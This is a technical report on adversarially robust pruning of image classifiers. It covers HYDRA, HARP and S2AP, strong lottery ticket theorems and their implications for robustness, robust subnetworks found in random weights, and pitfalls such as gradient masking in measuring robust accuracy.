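As with HYDRA, the results for HARP differ between papers, and by more than S2AP adds. For a ResNet-18 at 99% pruning with TRADES, Zhao and Wressnegger reported 77.9% benign and 45.5% robust accuracy for HARP. Piras and colleagues reran HARP and got 80.7% and 42.2%. S2AP raised their robust accuracy to 43.0%, which is still 2.5 points below the original result without it. S2AP has therefore not set a new best result for this network, though this doesn't invalidate the comparison within their own paper.

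It is also uncertain whether S2AP works by making the mask more stable. Piras and colleagues measure stability by counting the mask entries that differ from the first mask of the search. S2AP usually reduced this number on ResNet-18 and WRN-28-4. On VGG16 the original methods were often more stable, but S2AP still improved robust accuracy. Staying close to the first mask is also not obviously good. HYDRA and HARP both start from the ranking that magnitude pruning would give, and HYDRA's advantage over magnitude pruning comes from moving away from that ranking.

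## Strong lottery tickets and what the theorems imply for robustness

Edge-popup, unlike HYDRA, searches random weights, where it is not obvious that a good mask exists. The strong lottery ticket hypothesis is that a large enough random network contains one. Theorems from 2020 onwards prove this for several kinds of network, and with one extra step they also imply that random networks contain robust subnetworks.

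### Two versions of the hypothesis

Ramanujan and colleagues conjectured that a sufficiently large network with random weights contains an untrained subnetwork whose test accuracy matches that of a trained network with the same number of parameters.

The theorems concern a network's outputs instead of its accuracy. Let f be any target network of a given width and depth, η a permitted error and p a permitted probability of failure. If a random network g is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − p it has a mask m for which

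max over ‖x‖₂ ≤ 1 of ‖f(x) − g_m(x)‖₂ ≤ η

where g_m is the subnetwork that the mask leaves. A subnetwork that copies a trained network this closely also has about the same accuracy, since only images on which two classes nearly tie can change their answer. The reverse does not hold, because two networks can be equally accurate on a test set and still disagree on most other inputs. An attacker chooses inputs outside the test set, so only the version about outputs has consequences for robustness.

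### The experiments behind the conjecture

*Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* provided the first evidence, with learned masks that reached 65.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best simple rule reached 24%, or 41% when Zhou and colleagues also replaced every kept weight with a constant of the same sign. To explain these results, they suggest that masking is a form of training. The rule tends to drop weights that training was already moving toward zero, so setting them to zero continues that movement. In support of this, sparse networks trained better with the dropped weights fixed at zero than at their initial values.

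Edge-popup extended the result to ImageNet. The table shows the accuracy of subnetworks that keep 30% of the random weights, for two ways of drawing those weights.

| Random network | Weights kept | Normal weights | Signed constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.6 million | 61.7% | 68.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 13 million | 66.2% | 72.3% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 20.6 million | 68.0% | 73.3% |

A trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million weights also reaches 73.3%, so the best subnetwork matches a trained network of about its own size. The random network it came from had to be about three times as large, with 69 million weights. Training all of those weights gives 78.1%, so the subnetwork does not match the full trained network on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, however, when Ramanujan and colleagues made a six-layer convolutional network wide enough, half of its random weights did as well without training as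 the whole trained network. Widening helped even when they held the number of kept weights constant, which suggests that the benefit comes from having more masks to choose from.

The best density on CIFAR-10 was between 30% and 70%. Keeping every weight leaves the random network unchanged, while keeping very few leaves too few to form a good subnetwork. Ramanujan and colleagues also point out that the number of possible masks is largest at 50%. A network with N weights has roughly 2^N masks that keep half of them, but only about 2^(0.08N) that keep 1%. HYDRA's strongest results are at 1% density, where a random network has far fewer subnetworks to choose from and HYDRA depends on weights that are already good.

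The results also depend heavily on how the weights are drawn. In the table, "normal" means a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2/fan-in), and "signed constants" means that every weight equals plus or minus that standard deviation, with a random sign. Using signed constants adds 5 to 7 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell sharply when the weights came from a normal distribution narrower by a factor of √2 or from a uniform distribution.

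### Why random weights are enough

Ramanujan and colleagues argue informally that a very wide network almost certainly contains a subnetwork close to a good network. Suppose a given subnetwork has a tiny probability q of being close enough. If there are S subnetworks, the probability that none is close enough is about (1 − q)^S, which approaches zero as S grows. The formula treats the subnetworks as independent, which overlapping ones are not. The conclusion still holds because an infinitely wide network contains infinitely many subnetworks that do not overlap. The argument does not show how wide a real network must be.

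*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) gave the first bound on that width. The proof approximates the target one weight at a time. Among roughly 1/η random numbers between −1 and 1, one probably lies within η of any given weight, and the mask can keep that one and drop the rest. Doing this for every weight of a target with width d and depth l takes a random network of depth 2l and width of order d⁵l²/η². For a two-layer target no wider than 500, with η and p both 0.01, the explicit formula gives about 1.5 × 10²¹ neurons in each added layer.

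#### Subset sums

In *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020) greatly reduced this number by adding several random numbers instead of picking one. Suppose the target weight is 0.30 and the random numbers are 0.62, −0.35, 0.18, −0.71 and 0.44. The closest single number, 0.18, is off by 0.12, while the sum 0.62 − 0.35 = 0.27 is off by only 0.03.

Five numbers have 31 non-empty subsets, and each further number roughly doubles the count. The density of subset sums in the interval therefore grows exponentially, so the number of random values needed to get within η of a target grows only with log(1/η). George Lueker proved in 1998 that, for some constant C, if C·log(2/min(η, p)) numbers are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − p every target between −½ and ½ is within η of some subset sum.

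A network can add up such a subset if an extra layer sits between the input x and the output neuron. Each neuron i in the extra layer receives x through a random weight aᵢ, applies ReLU, and passes the result on through a random weight bᵢ. To imitate a single target weight w:

1. When x is positive, only neurons with positive aᵢ respond, and each contributes aᵢbᵢx. Choose a subset of them whose products aᵢbᵢ add up to about w.
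2. When x is negative, only neurons with negative aᵢ respond. Choose a second subset whose products also add up to about w.
3. Mask all the other connections. The output is now close to wx for either sign of x.

The extra layers explain why the random network is twice as deep as the target. All the output neurons in a layer can share the same extra neurons, each with its own mask on the weights bᵢ. For a target with d neurons in every layer, each extra layer therefore needs a width of only

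C·d·log(d²l / min(η, p))

For the two-layer example above, this is about 8,900 neurons if the constant C is 1, compared with 1.5 × 10²¹. The bound assumes that each layer of the target has a spectral norm of at most 1, so no layer can lengthen a vector. The same random network then works for all such targets, with a different mask for each.

Pensia and colleagues also show that a much smaller network is not enough. A network with N weights has at most 2^N masks. At least on the order of (1/η)^(d²) linear maps with d inputs and d outputs differ from one another by more than η, and each needs its own mask. So N must be at least about d²·log₂(1/η), whatever distribution the weights come from. For networks of constant depth, this matches the upper bound up to a logarithmic term in the width.

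Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata (2020), in *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need*, independently reached a similar result. They break each target weight into pieces of decreasing size, like the digits of a binary number, and find random weights that match each piece. They draw the random weights with a density proportional to 1/|w|, which puts many of them near zero and makes the small pieces easier to match. Their method needs a logarithmic number of neurons for each target weight, which Pensia and colleagues translate into a width of order d²·log(dl).

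#### The size of the resulting subnetwork

Pensia and colleagues tested the method on a two-layer MNIST network with 397,000 weights and 97.19% accuracy. They drew about 21 random numbers for each weight and used an exact solver to find the best subset. The resulting subnetwork had the same accuracy, but the search took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores. The subnetwork used 3.7 million random coefficients, or about nine per target weight, so even though it was pruned, it is several times larger than the network it imitates. The count is lower than 21 per weight probably because it includes only the numbers that the solver selected.

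Malach and colleagues' subnetwork has only a constant factor more weights than the target, but it sits inside a far larger random network. *Plant 'n' Seek* (2021) proves that strong tickets with sparse representations also exist. It also explains that pruning experiments cannot easily show how sparse a strong ticket can be, because they measure only the sparsity that current algorithms reach, which may be well short of what is possible.

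All of these constructions depend on removing individual weights. Malach and colleagues show that removing whole neurons from a random two-layer network is only about as powerful as training its last layer and leaving the first random. Such a model cannot efficiently approximate even one ReLU neuron.

### Attention and quantized weights

The first proofs cover fully connected ReLU networks. Later work extended them to convolutional networks, and *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues, 2025) extended them to attention, the part of a transformer that relates the items in its input to one another. Attention multiplies each item by two matrices, the query and key projections, and takes inner products between the results. The two matrices always appear together, so the target's pair acts as one combined matrix. The random network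 can approximate that matrix with its own pair, so it needs no extra layers. With H attention heads and input dimension d, a hidden dimension of order d·log(H·d^(3/2)/η) is enough for any input length.

The result extends to whole transformers only if they have no normalisation layers, and most transformers in use have them. There is some experimental evidence for transformers with these layers. Tsayag and Lindenbaum masked half the weights of a random Swin-T, a transformer for images, and reached 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.3% for a trained one.

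Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets*, study quantized weights, which can take only a finite set of evenly spaced values, so a subset sum can match its target exactly. The number of random values needed for an exact match is proportional to the number of bits per weight. The probability of failure falls exponentially as the network gets wider, whereas in earlier work on exact copies it fell only polynomially.

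Signed constants, which gave the best ImageNet results, are an extreme case of quantization. Pensia and colleagues' theorem does not cover them, because it requires a weight distribution with a continuous uniform part around zero. The normal distribution meets this condition, but adding and subtracting a single constant can only produce multiples of it. For networks with binary weights, Kumar and colleagues cite a 2022 theorem by Sreenivasan and colleagues, which requires the random network to be both deeper and wider by logarithmic factors.

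### From close outputs to robustness

Pensia and colleagues mention that pruning algorithms will have to deal with adversarial examples, but their theorem is about approximation. The following derivation of what the theorem implies for robustness is this report's own.

Let y be the correct class of an image x, and let x′ be any image that the attacker may produce from x. The target's margin on x′ is the gap between its output for the correct class and its highest output for any other class:

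M(x′) = f_y(x′) − max over j ≠ y of f_j(x′)

Suppose every output of the subnetwork g_m lies within η of the target's output, on every allowed x′. For each wrong class j, the subnetwork's own gap is then at least

(f_y(x′) − η) − (f_j(x′) + η) ≥ M(x′) − 2η

If M(x′) exceeds 2η for every allowed x′, this gap is always positive, and no permitted attack on x can change the subnetwork's answer. For example, suppose the worst attack leaves the target with outputs of 2.0 for the correct class and 1.7 for the runner-up. With η = 0.1, the subnetwork's outputs are at least 1.9 and at most 1.8, so it still answers correctly. With η = 0.2 they could be 1.8 and 1.9, and the guarantee fails. (The theorems bound the combined error over all outputs, so a margin above √2·η is in fact enough.)

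The subnetwork's robust accuracy is therefore at least the share of test images on which the target's margin stays above 2η under every allowed attack. By the same inequality, an attack that makes the target wrong by more than 2η also makes the subnetwork wrong. A random network large enough to contain a copy of a robust target also contains copies of fragile networks with the same architecture, so the theorems give no reason to expect a strong ticket to be robust unless the search selects for robustness.

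### Do the premises hold?

#### A robust target

We must have a robust network to copy, or at least know that one exists. Adversarial training produces networks that withstand AutoAttack on about half of the CIFAR-10 test images, but a close copy of such a network is likely to share any adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed. Copying a certified network avoids this problem only if the certificate also gives a lower bound on the margin, because a correct answer with a margin close to zero could change in the copy.

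This condition is weaker for exact copies. If the weights are quantized and the subnetwork matches the target exactly, η is zero, so both networks give the same outputs on every input and have the same robust accuracy. An exact match requires the target's weights to come from the same set of quantized values as the subnetwork's.

#### Coverage of the perturbed inputs

The theorems bound the error over every input in a ball of radius 1, including images that no dataset contains, but this ball is too small for ordinary images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1, so its length can reach √3072, or about 55.4. Perturbed images must also keep their values in this range, so a ball of that radius contains them all. In a ReLU network without bias terms, scaling the input scales the output by the same factor, so the error on the larger ball is at most 55.4 times the error on the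 small one. Dividing η by 55.4 compensates for this and raises the logarithm in the width bound by only about 4, from 17.7 in the example.

This premise therefore holds for a mask built to copy a target's outputs, but not necessarily for one that edge-popup finds on benign images. Edge-popup selects a mask for correct answers on those images and does not constrain the network's outputs on inputs between them.

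#### A large enough random network

Robust targets tend to be large, and *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity* (2020) reports that robust winning tickets need more capacity too. The required width of the random network grows only slightly faster than the target's. If robustness requires a target four times as wide, the random network must be a little more than four times as wide, and its layers have about 16 times as many weights.

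The restriction on spectral norms matters more, because nothing in ordinary adversarial training keeps them below 1. Dividing each layer's weights by its norm solves this, but it also divides the margin by the product of all the norms. For eight layers with a norm of 3, the margin shrinks by a factor of 6,561. The width depends on η only through a logarithm, so this adds about 9 to the logarithm. Orseau and colleagues cover the general case, with no limit on the norms. The precision needed for each weight can then grow exponentially with depth, but the number of neurons per target weight grows only about linearly. Under a polynomial bound such as that of Malach and colleagues, the network's size would grow exponentially with depth.

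So a random network that is moderately wider than a robust target, and twice as deep, very probably contains a robust subnetwork. This applies most directly to fully connected networks, but most robust image classifiers are convolutional and need the later versions of the theorem. The required size also depends on the constant C, which Pensia and colleagues do not calculate, so we cannot use the theorem to determine whether a particular random network, such as a ResNet-18, is large enough. The required size may well be larger than necessary, since edge-popup needed only about three times the weights of a ResNet-34 to match its accuracy. But matching a network's outputs on every perturbed image is a stricter requirement than matching its accuracy.

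### Whether anyone can find the mask

The proofs show that a suitable mask exists, but they do not give a practical way to find it. The subset-sum method needs the target network's weights, so someone must first train a robust network, which is smaller than the subnetwork that copies it. Edge-popup avoids this by learning from data, but no theorem guarantees that it will find such a mask.

Malach and colleagues show that, under standard hardness assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find the best mask for every data distribution. They argue that an efficient search for the best mask in a random three-layer network would also yield a nearly optimal two-layer network, and earlier work had shown that learning the best two-layer ReLU network is computationally hard in general. The robust version is at least as hard, because a search that handles any perturbation budget must also handle a budget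 of zero.

These worst-case results rest on the hardness of ordinary training, and they rule out a guarantee that covers all data. They don't show that edge-popup must fail, since gradient descent trains networks well on real images despite that hardness. A guarantee for realistic data remains possible, and the goals Pensia and colleagues list for future work include an algorithm that provably works under mild assumptions on the data.

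In experiments, the search seems to limit how good a subnetwork is found. Pensia and colleagues ran edge-popup on MNIST networks with the structure used in their proof and on ordinary wide networks with about the same number of parameters. Both kinds should be about equally able to approximate a target, but their accuracies differed. Christopherson and colleagues consider the existence of strong tickets settled and finding them the main difficulty. They argue that even the right density for each layer helps only if the initial scores are close enough to the desired mask. *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets* (2021) reports that a search with an adversarial loss does find robust subnetworks in random networks.

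These theorems do not cover HYDRA's masks, because HYDRA prunes trained weights. The proofs assume that every weight is drawn independently from a known distribution, but training makes the weights depend on one another and on the data. A robust mask also trivially exists in HYDRA's case, because a mask that keeps every weight of a robust network is robust. It would be more useful to know how few weights can preserve that robustness, but the subset-sum argument does not help with this, because it uses several random weights for each target weight, while HYDRA keeps one weight in a hundred.

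## Robust subnetworks in networks never trained to be robust

HYDRA normally prunes a network that adversarial training has already made robust, so its main results don't show how much robustness a mask can provide by itself. One way to test this is to run the same search on weights that weren't trained to be robust. Sehwag and colleagues used weights from ordinary training, and Yonggan Fu and colleagues used random weights.

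### Pruning for a different goal than training

Sehwag and colleagues trained three VGG16 networks on CIFAR-10, one on benign images, one on adversarial examples, and one for randomized smoothing. They then searched each network for subnetworks with half its weights, using a different loss for each search and no fine-tuning. Each column of the table gives one kind of search and the accuracy it aimed for.

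| Training of the dense network | Benign search: benign accuracy | Adversarial search: robust accuracy | Smoothing search: certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 95.0% | 43.5% | 53.0% |
| Adversarial | 94.1% | 51.4% | 63.6% |
| Randomized smoothing | 93.7% | 48.8% | 60.7% |

The dense network with benign training had 0% robust accuracy, but a subnetwork containing half of its weights had 43.5%. This is more than four fifths of the 51.9% that the dense network with adversarial training achieved. In this experiment, the loss used for the search mattered more than the loss used for training, since choosing a mask raised the benign network's robust accuracy by 43.5 points and switching to adversarially trained weights added only another 7.9.

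The 43.5% comes from a PGD attack. The dense adversarially trained network was 3.6 points less robust under AutoAttack than under PGD, so the subnetwork's true figure is probably a few points lower too. Sehwag and colleagues kept most training settings the same for pruning, so the search may have used the 500,000 extra images from the adversarial training recipe.

The 63.6% certified accuracy is higher than any robust accuracy in the table, but it covers smaller perturbations. Robust accuracy is measured against attacks that change each colour value by up to 8/255, and certified accuracy against changes of up to 2/255. More precisely, the certificate covers perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 110/255. Changing all 3,072 values of an image by 2/255 gives a length of about 111/255, so the certificate covers almost every attack of that size. Changing them all by 8/255 gives a length of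 443/255, which is far outside the certificate. The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the network's answer on a single image.

Results within the certified column can be compared fairly, and the best subnetwork there unexpectedly came from the adversarially trained network. It beat even the dense network trained for smoothing, which had 61.1%. Extra training does not explain this, because the same search on the network trained for smoothing gave only 60.7%. On SVHN, a subnetwork of an adversarially trained network had 61.3%, compared with 60.1% for a dense network trained for smoothing. These gaps are small and have no error bars, so they are weak evidence that adversarial training gives better weights for smoothing.

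### Robust scratch tickets

In *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets*, Fu and colleagues minimised the same objective as HYDRA but drew the weights at random and never changed them. They call a subnetwork found this way a robust scratch ticket. On CIFAR-10, they trained the scores for 160 epochs, perturbing every batch with seven steps of PGD, and kept the same fraction of the weights in every layer.

The adversarially trained dense ResNet-18 had 81.7% benign accuracy and 50.2% robust accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack. A ticket that kept 20% of the random weights came within 2.43 points on benign images and 2.08 points under attack. Tickets did about as well at densities from 5% to 40%. Above 60%, accuracy fell because the subnetwork was too close to the full random network, which performs near chance.

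On ImageNet, Fu and colleagues compared tickets from larger networks with a small dense network of similar size. They ran the search for 100 epochs with a one-step attack. The table gives benign accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Network | Weights | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, dense, adversarially trained | 11.17 million | 56.3 / 37.1 | 50.4 / 25.5 |
| Ticket with 40% of a random ResNet-50 | 9.41 million | 53.8 / 35.2 | 46.4 / 22.0 |
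| Ticket with 25% of a random ResNet-101 | 10.62 million | 60.6 / 40.7 | 54.8 / 26.7 |

The ticket from ResNet-101 beats the trained ResNet-18 on every measure, but the comparison favours the ticket. The random ResNet-101 has nearly four times as many weights as ResNet-18, and the ticket keeps ResNet-101's much greater depth. An adversarially trained sparse ResNet-101 with 10.62 million weights would be a better comparison. The ticket from ResNet-50, which has only about twice as many weights as ResNet-18 before pruning, did worse than ResNet-18 on every measure.

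#### Initialisation and structure

The search succeeded with all four tested methods of drawing the random weights. Signed constants gave the most robust subnetworks at every density, just as they gave Ramanujan and colleagues the most accurate ones with a benign loss.

The search still found tickets when it had to remove whole rows or whole kernels (the small grids of weights that a filter applies to each input channel), but they were less robust than when it could remove single weights. When it had to remove whole channels, Fu and colleagues found no ticket with decent robustness. They suggest that a large block of random weights is unlikely to extract useful features by luck. This fits the proof by Malach and colleagues that removing whole neurons from a random two-layer network is much less powerful than removing single weights.

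#### What fine-tuning adds

At densities from 1% to 20%, adversarially fine-tuning the surviving weights from their random values usually improved robust accuracy, with changes ranging from −0.22 to +3.52 points. As a control, Fu and colleagues kept the mask, drew new random weights and trained those adversarially. At densities from 5% to 20%, the resulting networks were no more robust than the untrained tickets, and sometimes less. They were more robust than the untrained tickets only at extremely low densities, such as 1%, in the larger WideResNet-32.

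So the search had fitted the mask to one particular set of random weights. Frankle and Carbin's tickets also lost benign accuracy when given new starting values. The small gain from fine-tuning suggests that, at moderate densities, choosing the mask achieves nearly as much as training the same sparse network could.

### Which weights give the best subnetworks

Fu and colleagues ran the same search on adversarially trained, random and normally trained networks. Subnetworks of adversarially trained networks were always the most robust. Those of random networks came next, and those of normally trained networks came last. Some subnetworks of normally trained networks still had decent robustness, even when the dense network had almost none. The gap between random and normally trained weights was larger at budgets of 12/255 and 16/255.

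Adversarially trained weights unsurprisingly come first. Sehwag and colleagues also found them better than normally trained ones, by 51.4% to 43.5%. But their experiment did not include random weights, so the evidence for the more surprising claim that random weights are better than normally trained ones comes from the experiments of Fu and colleagues.

To explain this, they passed clean images and copies with random noise of size ε through a normally trained ResNet-18 and an adversarially trained one, then compared the outputs of the last convolutional layer. The distance between clean and noisy outputs was large for the normally trained network and small for the adversarially trained one. They concluded that normal training makes the weights sensitive to small changes, and that the subnetworks inherit this sensitivity.

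The explanation is plausible but hardly tested. The measurement uses the dense networks, not the subnetworks, and random noise, which is much milder than an attack. It also compares only three sets of weights, which differ in many other ways, including their distribution. The random networks used signed constants, which make better tickets than other random weights, while training leaves weights of many different sizes. Shuffling a normally trained network's weights within each layer would keep their sizes but destroy what training had learned. If the shuffled network's subnetworks were as poor as the original's, the cause would be the distribution, not the sensitivity.

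The advantage of adversarially trained weights also depends on the task. Fu and colleagues searched a ResNet-18 that they had trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 for subnetworks that classify CIFAR-100. At 5% density, these were 1.68 points less robust than subnetworks found in random weights. On SVHN, the gap reached 2.75 points. Adversarial training therefore prepares weights for the task it was done on, and random weights can be a better source of robust subnetworks for another task. A single random network can also serve many tasks, each with its own mask, or support a defence that switches at random between several masks.

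Piras and colleagues ran both HYDRA and the scratch-ticket search for 20 epochs, so the two methods can be compared at several pruning ratios. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, without fine-tuning.

| Source of the weights | 80% pruned | 90% pruned | 95% pruned | 99% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (HYDRA) | 48.6% | 47.4% | 45.6% | 35.2% |
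| Random | 33.6% | 34.4% | 34.9% | 32.7% |

Adversarial training adds 15 points at 80% pruning but only 2.5 at 99%. On WRN-28-4, the gain falls from 15.8 points to 5.0. The difference at 80% is not due to the weights alone, because HYDRA's search also starts from a useful ranking of the weights, which random weights cannot provide. The small difference at 99% is more informative. It suggests that keeping only 1% of the weights discards most of the benefit of adversarial training, at least when every layer keeps the same fraction of its weights and no fine-tuning follows.

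### Replications since 2021

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) independently confirmed the main result with even simpler weights in *Robust Binary Models by Pruning Randomly-initialized Networks*. They set every weight to +1 or −1 at random and searched for a mask with an adversarial loss. They switched off the biases and the trainable parameters of batch normalisation, so gradient descent trained only the scores. The replication by Piras and colleagues was less successful. The table compares dense adversarially trained networks with random networks at 80% pruning, all on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. The 160-epoch search is the original by Fu and colleagues, the 400-epoch search is by Liu and colleagues, and the 20-epoch searches are by Piras and colleagues.

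| Network | Length of the search | Dense, adversarially trained | Subnetwork of random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 160 epochs | 46.4% | 42.6% |
| ResNet-34 | 400 epochs | 43.3% | 43.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 20 epochs | 49.4% | 33.6% |
| WRN-28-4 | 20 epochs | 50.1% | 34.6% |
| VGG16 | 20 epochs | 45.1% | 11.0% |

Under AutoAttack, the original ticket with 20% of the weights is 3.8 points behind the dense network, up from 2.1. This may be partly noise, because tickets with 5%, 10% and 30% of the weights were only 0.6 to 1.3 points behind.

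Liu and colleagues' subnetwork matched the robust accuracy of their dense network almost exactly, but the dense network was a weak baseline. Its robust accuracy of 43.3% is lower than that of the smaller ResNet-18 in either of the other papers. The result still shows that a mask on random signs can reach respectable robustness under a strong attack.

Piras and colleagues got much worse results, most likely because their search was an eighth as long as the original. They also used the TRADES loss, so the effect of search length is hard to isolate. On SVHN, the short search was enough to find a subnetwork of the random ResNet-18 at 80% pruning with 44.6% robust accuracy, compared with 42.1% for the dense network, although its benign accuracy was 5.7 points lower.

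The failure on VGG16 is harder to dismiss. Its tickets scored close to the 10% chance level on CIFAR-10 at every pruning ratio and also did badly on SVHN. Fu et al. and Liu et al. tested only residual networks, in which shortcut connections carry signals past each block of layers. VGG16 has no shortcuts, so its signals must pass through every random layer. A longer search might succeed, but nobody has shown that robust scratch tickets exist in a deep network without shortcuts.

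#### Heavier pruning and harder datasets

With equal shares in every layer, heavy pruning hurts random networks badly. Liu and colleagues measured 34.6% robust accuracy at 99% pruning, and their rerun of the original scratch-ticket method gave 35.0%. They improved on this by setting the number of weights m_l that each layer keeps to

m_l ∝ n_l^p

where n_l is the size of the layer. With p = 1, every layer keeps an equal share. With p = 0, every layer keeps the same number of weights, up to its full size. They chose p = 0.1 for 99% pruning, so a layer 1,000 times as large as another keeps only about twice as many weights. This raised robust accuracy to 44.9%, and a better choice of starting scores brought it to 45.1%. HYDRA with the same layer shares reached 42.7%, but the search on random weights took 400 epochs, longer than HYDRA's whole pipeline.

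The random networks fell behind on harder data. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Liu and colleagues' subnetwork had 33.0% robust accuracy at 2/255, compared with 43.2% for HYDRA and 53.9% for a dense adversarially trained network. Most of this gap may come from limiting the weights to two values, because a dense network with trained binary weights reached only 34.2%.

Liu and colleagues also looked at which weights survived. In two consecutive layers, their search had removed every weight from about 40% of the channels, and the empty outputs of the first layer matched the empty inputs of the second. Random pruning at the same ratio would almost never empty a channel. So the search can remove whole channels when it can also remove single weights from the rest, even though it failed when Fu and colleagues let it remove only whole channels.

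### What "without any training" means

Fu and colleagues describe their tickets as having "inborn robustness" and needing no model training. The weights do stay fixed, but the mask comes from a long optimisation on adversarial examples. This search trains one score per weight, so it has as many trainable parameters as ordinary training.

The search also takes about as much computation as adversarial training of the weights. Each batch needs seven forward and backward passes to build the attack and one more to update the scores. Adversarial training with the same attack also needs eight passes, while ordinary training needs one. Similarly, Christopherson and colleagues say that finding a strong ticket in a benign search takes essentially the same computation as standard training. The search must also keep the whole dense network in memory, because the network becomes sparse only when the search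 ends.

#### How much information a mask can hold

A mask that keeps a share d of N weights is one of about 2^(N·H(d)) possible masks, where

H(d) = −d·log₂ d − (1 − d)·log₂(1 − d)

Specifying a mask of density d takes up to H(d) bits per weight, where H is the binary entropy. At 20% density this is 0.72 bits, so the mask for a ResNet-18 with 11.17 million weights can hold about 8.1 million bits, or 1 MB. The weights themselves would take 45 MB at 32 bits each, but they can be regenerated from a short random seed. Almost all of the ticket's information about the task must therefore be in the mask, and the rest is in the signal means and variances that batch normalisation records.

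A megabyte is small for a neural network, but a mask of that size could store all the CIFAR-10 training labels nearly 50 times over. Each of the 50,000 labels is one of ten classes and needs at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so together they need at most 166,000 bits. Even at 1% density, where H(d) is only 0.08, a ResNet-34 mask could store them about ten times. These figures are upper limits and do not show how much of the capacity the search uses, but they rule out the idea that a mask is too simple to store what adversarial training would normally put in the weights.

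With signed constants, searching for a subnetwork is almost the same as training. The search sets each weight to either zero or a fixed constant. Most people would call BinaryConnect, which Liu and colleagues used to produce binary versions of other networks, a training method. It keeps a real number for each weight, uses only the sign in the forward pass, and updates the number with a straight-through estimator. Edge-popup does the same, except that it chooses between zero and a constant instead of between −1 and +1, and must keep a set share of the weights.

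Fu and colleagues' results support their more careful claim that robustness does not require adversarial training of the weights. The results do not show that robustness is possible without any adversarial optimisation.

### Did the search find the robustness or create it?

The search changes no weights, so in a literal sense the robust subnetwork it finds was there from the start. The existence theorems imply that a wide enough random network must contain one. How well the search works also depends on the network it starts from. It works better with signed constants than with other random weights, better with random weights than with normally trained ones, and hardly at all with a random VGG16. If the search could create robustness from any network, the choice of weights should matter less.

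However, the existence of a robust subnetwork means little when there are around 2^8,000,000 masks to choose from, very probably including many that leave accurate but fragile subnetworks. The mask separates the robust subnetworks from the fragile ones, and only the adversarial search selects for it. When Sehwag and colleagues searched a single network for different goals, robustness depended on the loss used in the search. It also depended on the quality of the attack used, since Fu and colleagues got more robust tickets with seven steps of PGD than with one-step attacks.

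The results on larger groups of weights also suggest that most of the robustness comes from the mask rather than the random weights. Removing whole 3 × 3 kernels gives nine weights a single mask entry, so the mask can hold only about a ninth as much information, and the tickets become less robust. Removing whole channels leaves far fewer entries, and the robustness disappears. If the random weights already contained most of the robustness, a much simpler mask should be enough to reveal it. The evidence is not conclusive, because removing large blocks also limits which functions the subnetwork can compute.

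On balance, the search seems to do most of the work, and the random weights serve as raw material of varying quality. Several experiments could test this more directly:

- Search random weights with a benign loss and attack the result with AutoAttack. If random weights contribute robustness of their own, some should appear without adversarial examples. Fu and colleagues varied the attack in their search but always used one.
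- Limit the information in the mask without removing blocks. Picking the best of 1,000 random masks takes about 10 bits, and picking the best of a million takes about 20. If robust accuracy rises substantially after a few hundred bits, the weights supply most of the robustness. If it needs millions, the mask does.
- Keep the mask, draw new random signs and test the subnetwork without training it. Any robustness that remains must come from the pattern of connections. Fu and colleagues drew new weights but then trained them, which hides this effect.
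- Train a sparse robust network, then return its weights to their initial random values. Christopherson and colleagues ran this test for benign accuracy with movement pruning. The adversarial version would show whether ordinary adversarial pruning also produces scratch tickets as a by-product.
- Run the adversarial search on images with random labels. If it fits those labels about as well as the real ones, it can impose almost any behaviour on random weights, and finding a robust subnetwork says little about the weights themselves.

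## How the robustness of pruned networks is tested

HYDRA's VGG16 with 95% of its weights removed has a robust accuracy of 48.7%. This means that on 48.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images, a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts failed to make the network give a wrong answer. Some other change within the budget might still fool it on those images. When an attack misses an adversarial example that exists, the image counts as robust, so

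measured robust accuracy = true robust accuracy + share of images where the attack missed an adversarial example

A comparison between two pruning methods is therefore reliable only if the last term is about the same for both.

### How gradient masking inflates robust accuracy

Gradient masking happens when a network is still vulnerable to attack but its gradients are misleading. Suppose a classifier first rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16. A tiny change to the image then usually has no effect, so the gradient of the loss with respect to the image is zero almost everywhere. PGD follows this gradient, so it leaves the image unchanged, and measured robust accuracy stays close to benign accuracy. But changing a value by 8 can still make it round to a different multiple of 16, and an attack that only queries the network can find such changes.

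A mask cannot add a rounding step, but it could hide gradients in other ways. For example, a mask that makes the outputs larger can weaken PGD on the cross-entropy loss without changing any predicted class. A mask could also make the loss so uneven that the gradient at one point poorly predicts the loss one step away.

### Why the test attack should differ from the search attack

HYDRA searches for a mask that lowers the loss on images perturbed by ten steps of PGD. A new mask can lower that loss by making the network more robust or by making PGD miss the adversarial examples, and the score updates do not distinguish between the two. Because the search has so many masks to choose from, it may well find some that mainly make PGD fail.

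Training the weights carries the same risk. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports AutoAttack results for a PreActResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with several attacks that need little compute. With R-FGSM, a one-step attack from a random starting point, the network had 43.2% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 but 0% at 12/255. With N-FGSM, another one-step attack, it had 44.4% and 30.3% at the same budgets. The two differ by only 1.2 percentage points at 8/255, so testing at that budget alone would not reveal the collapse of the R-FGSM network at 12/255.

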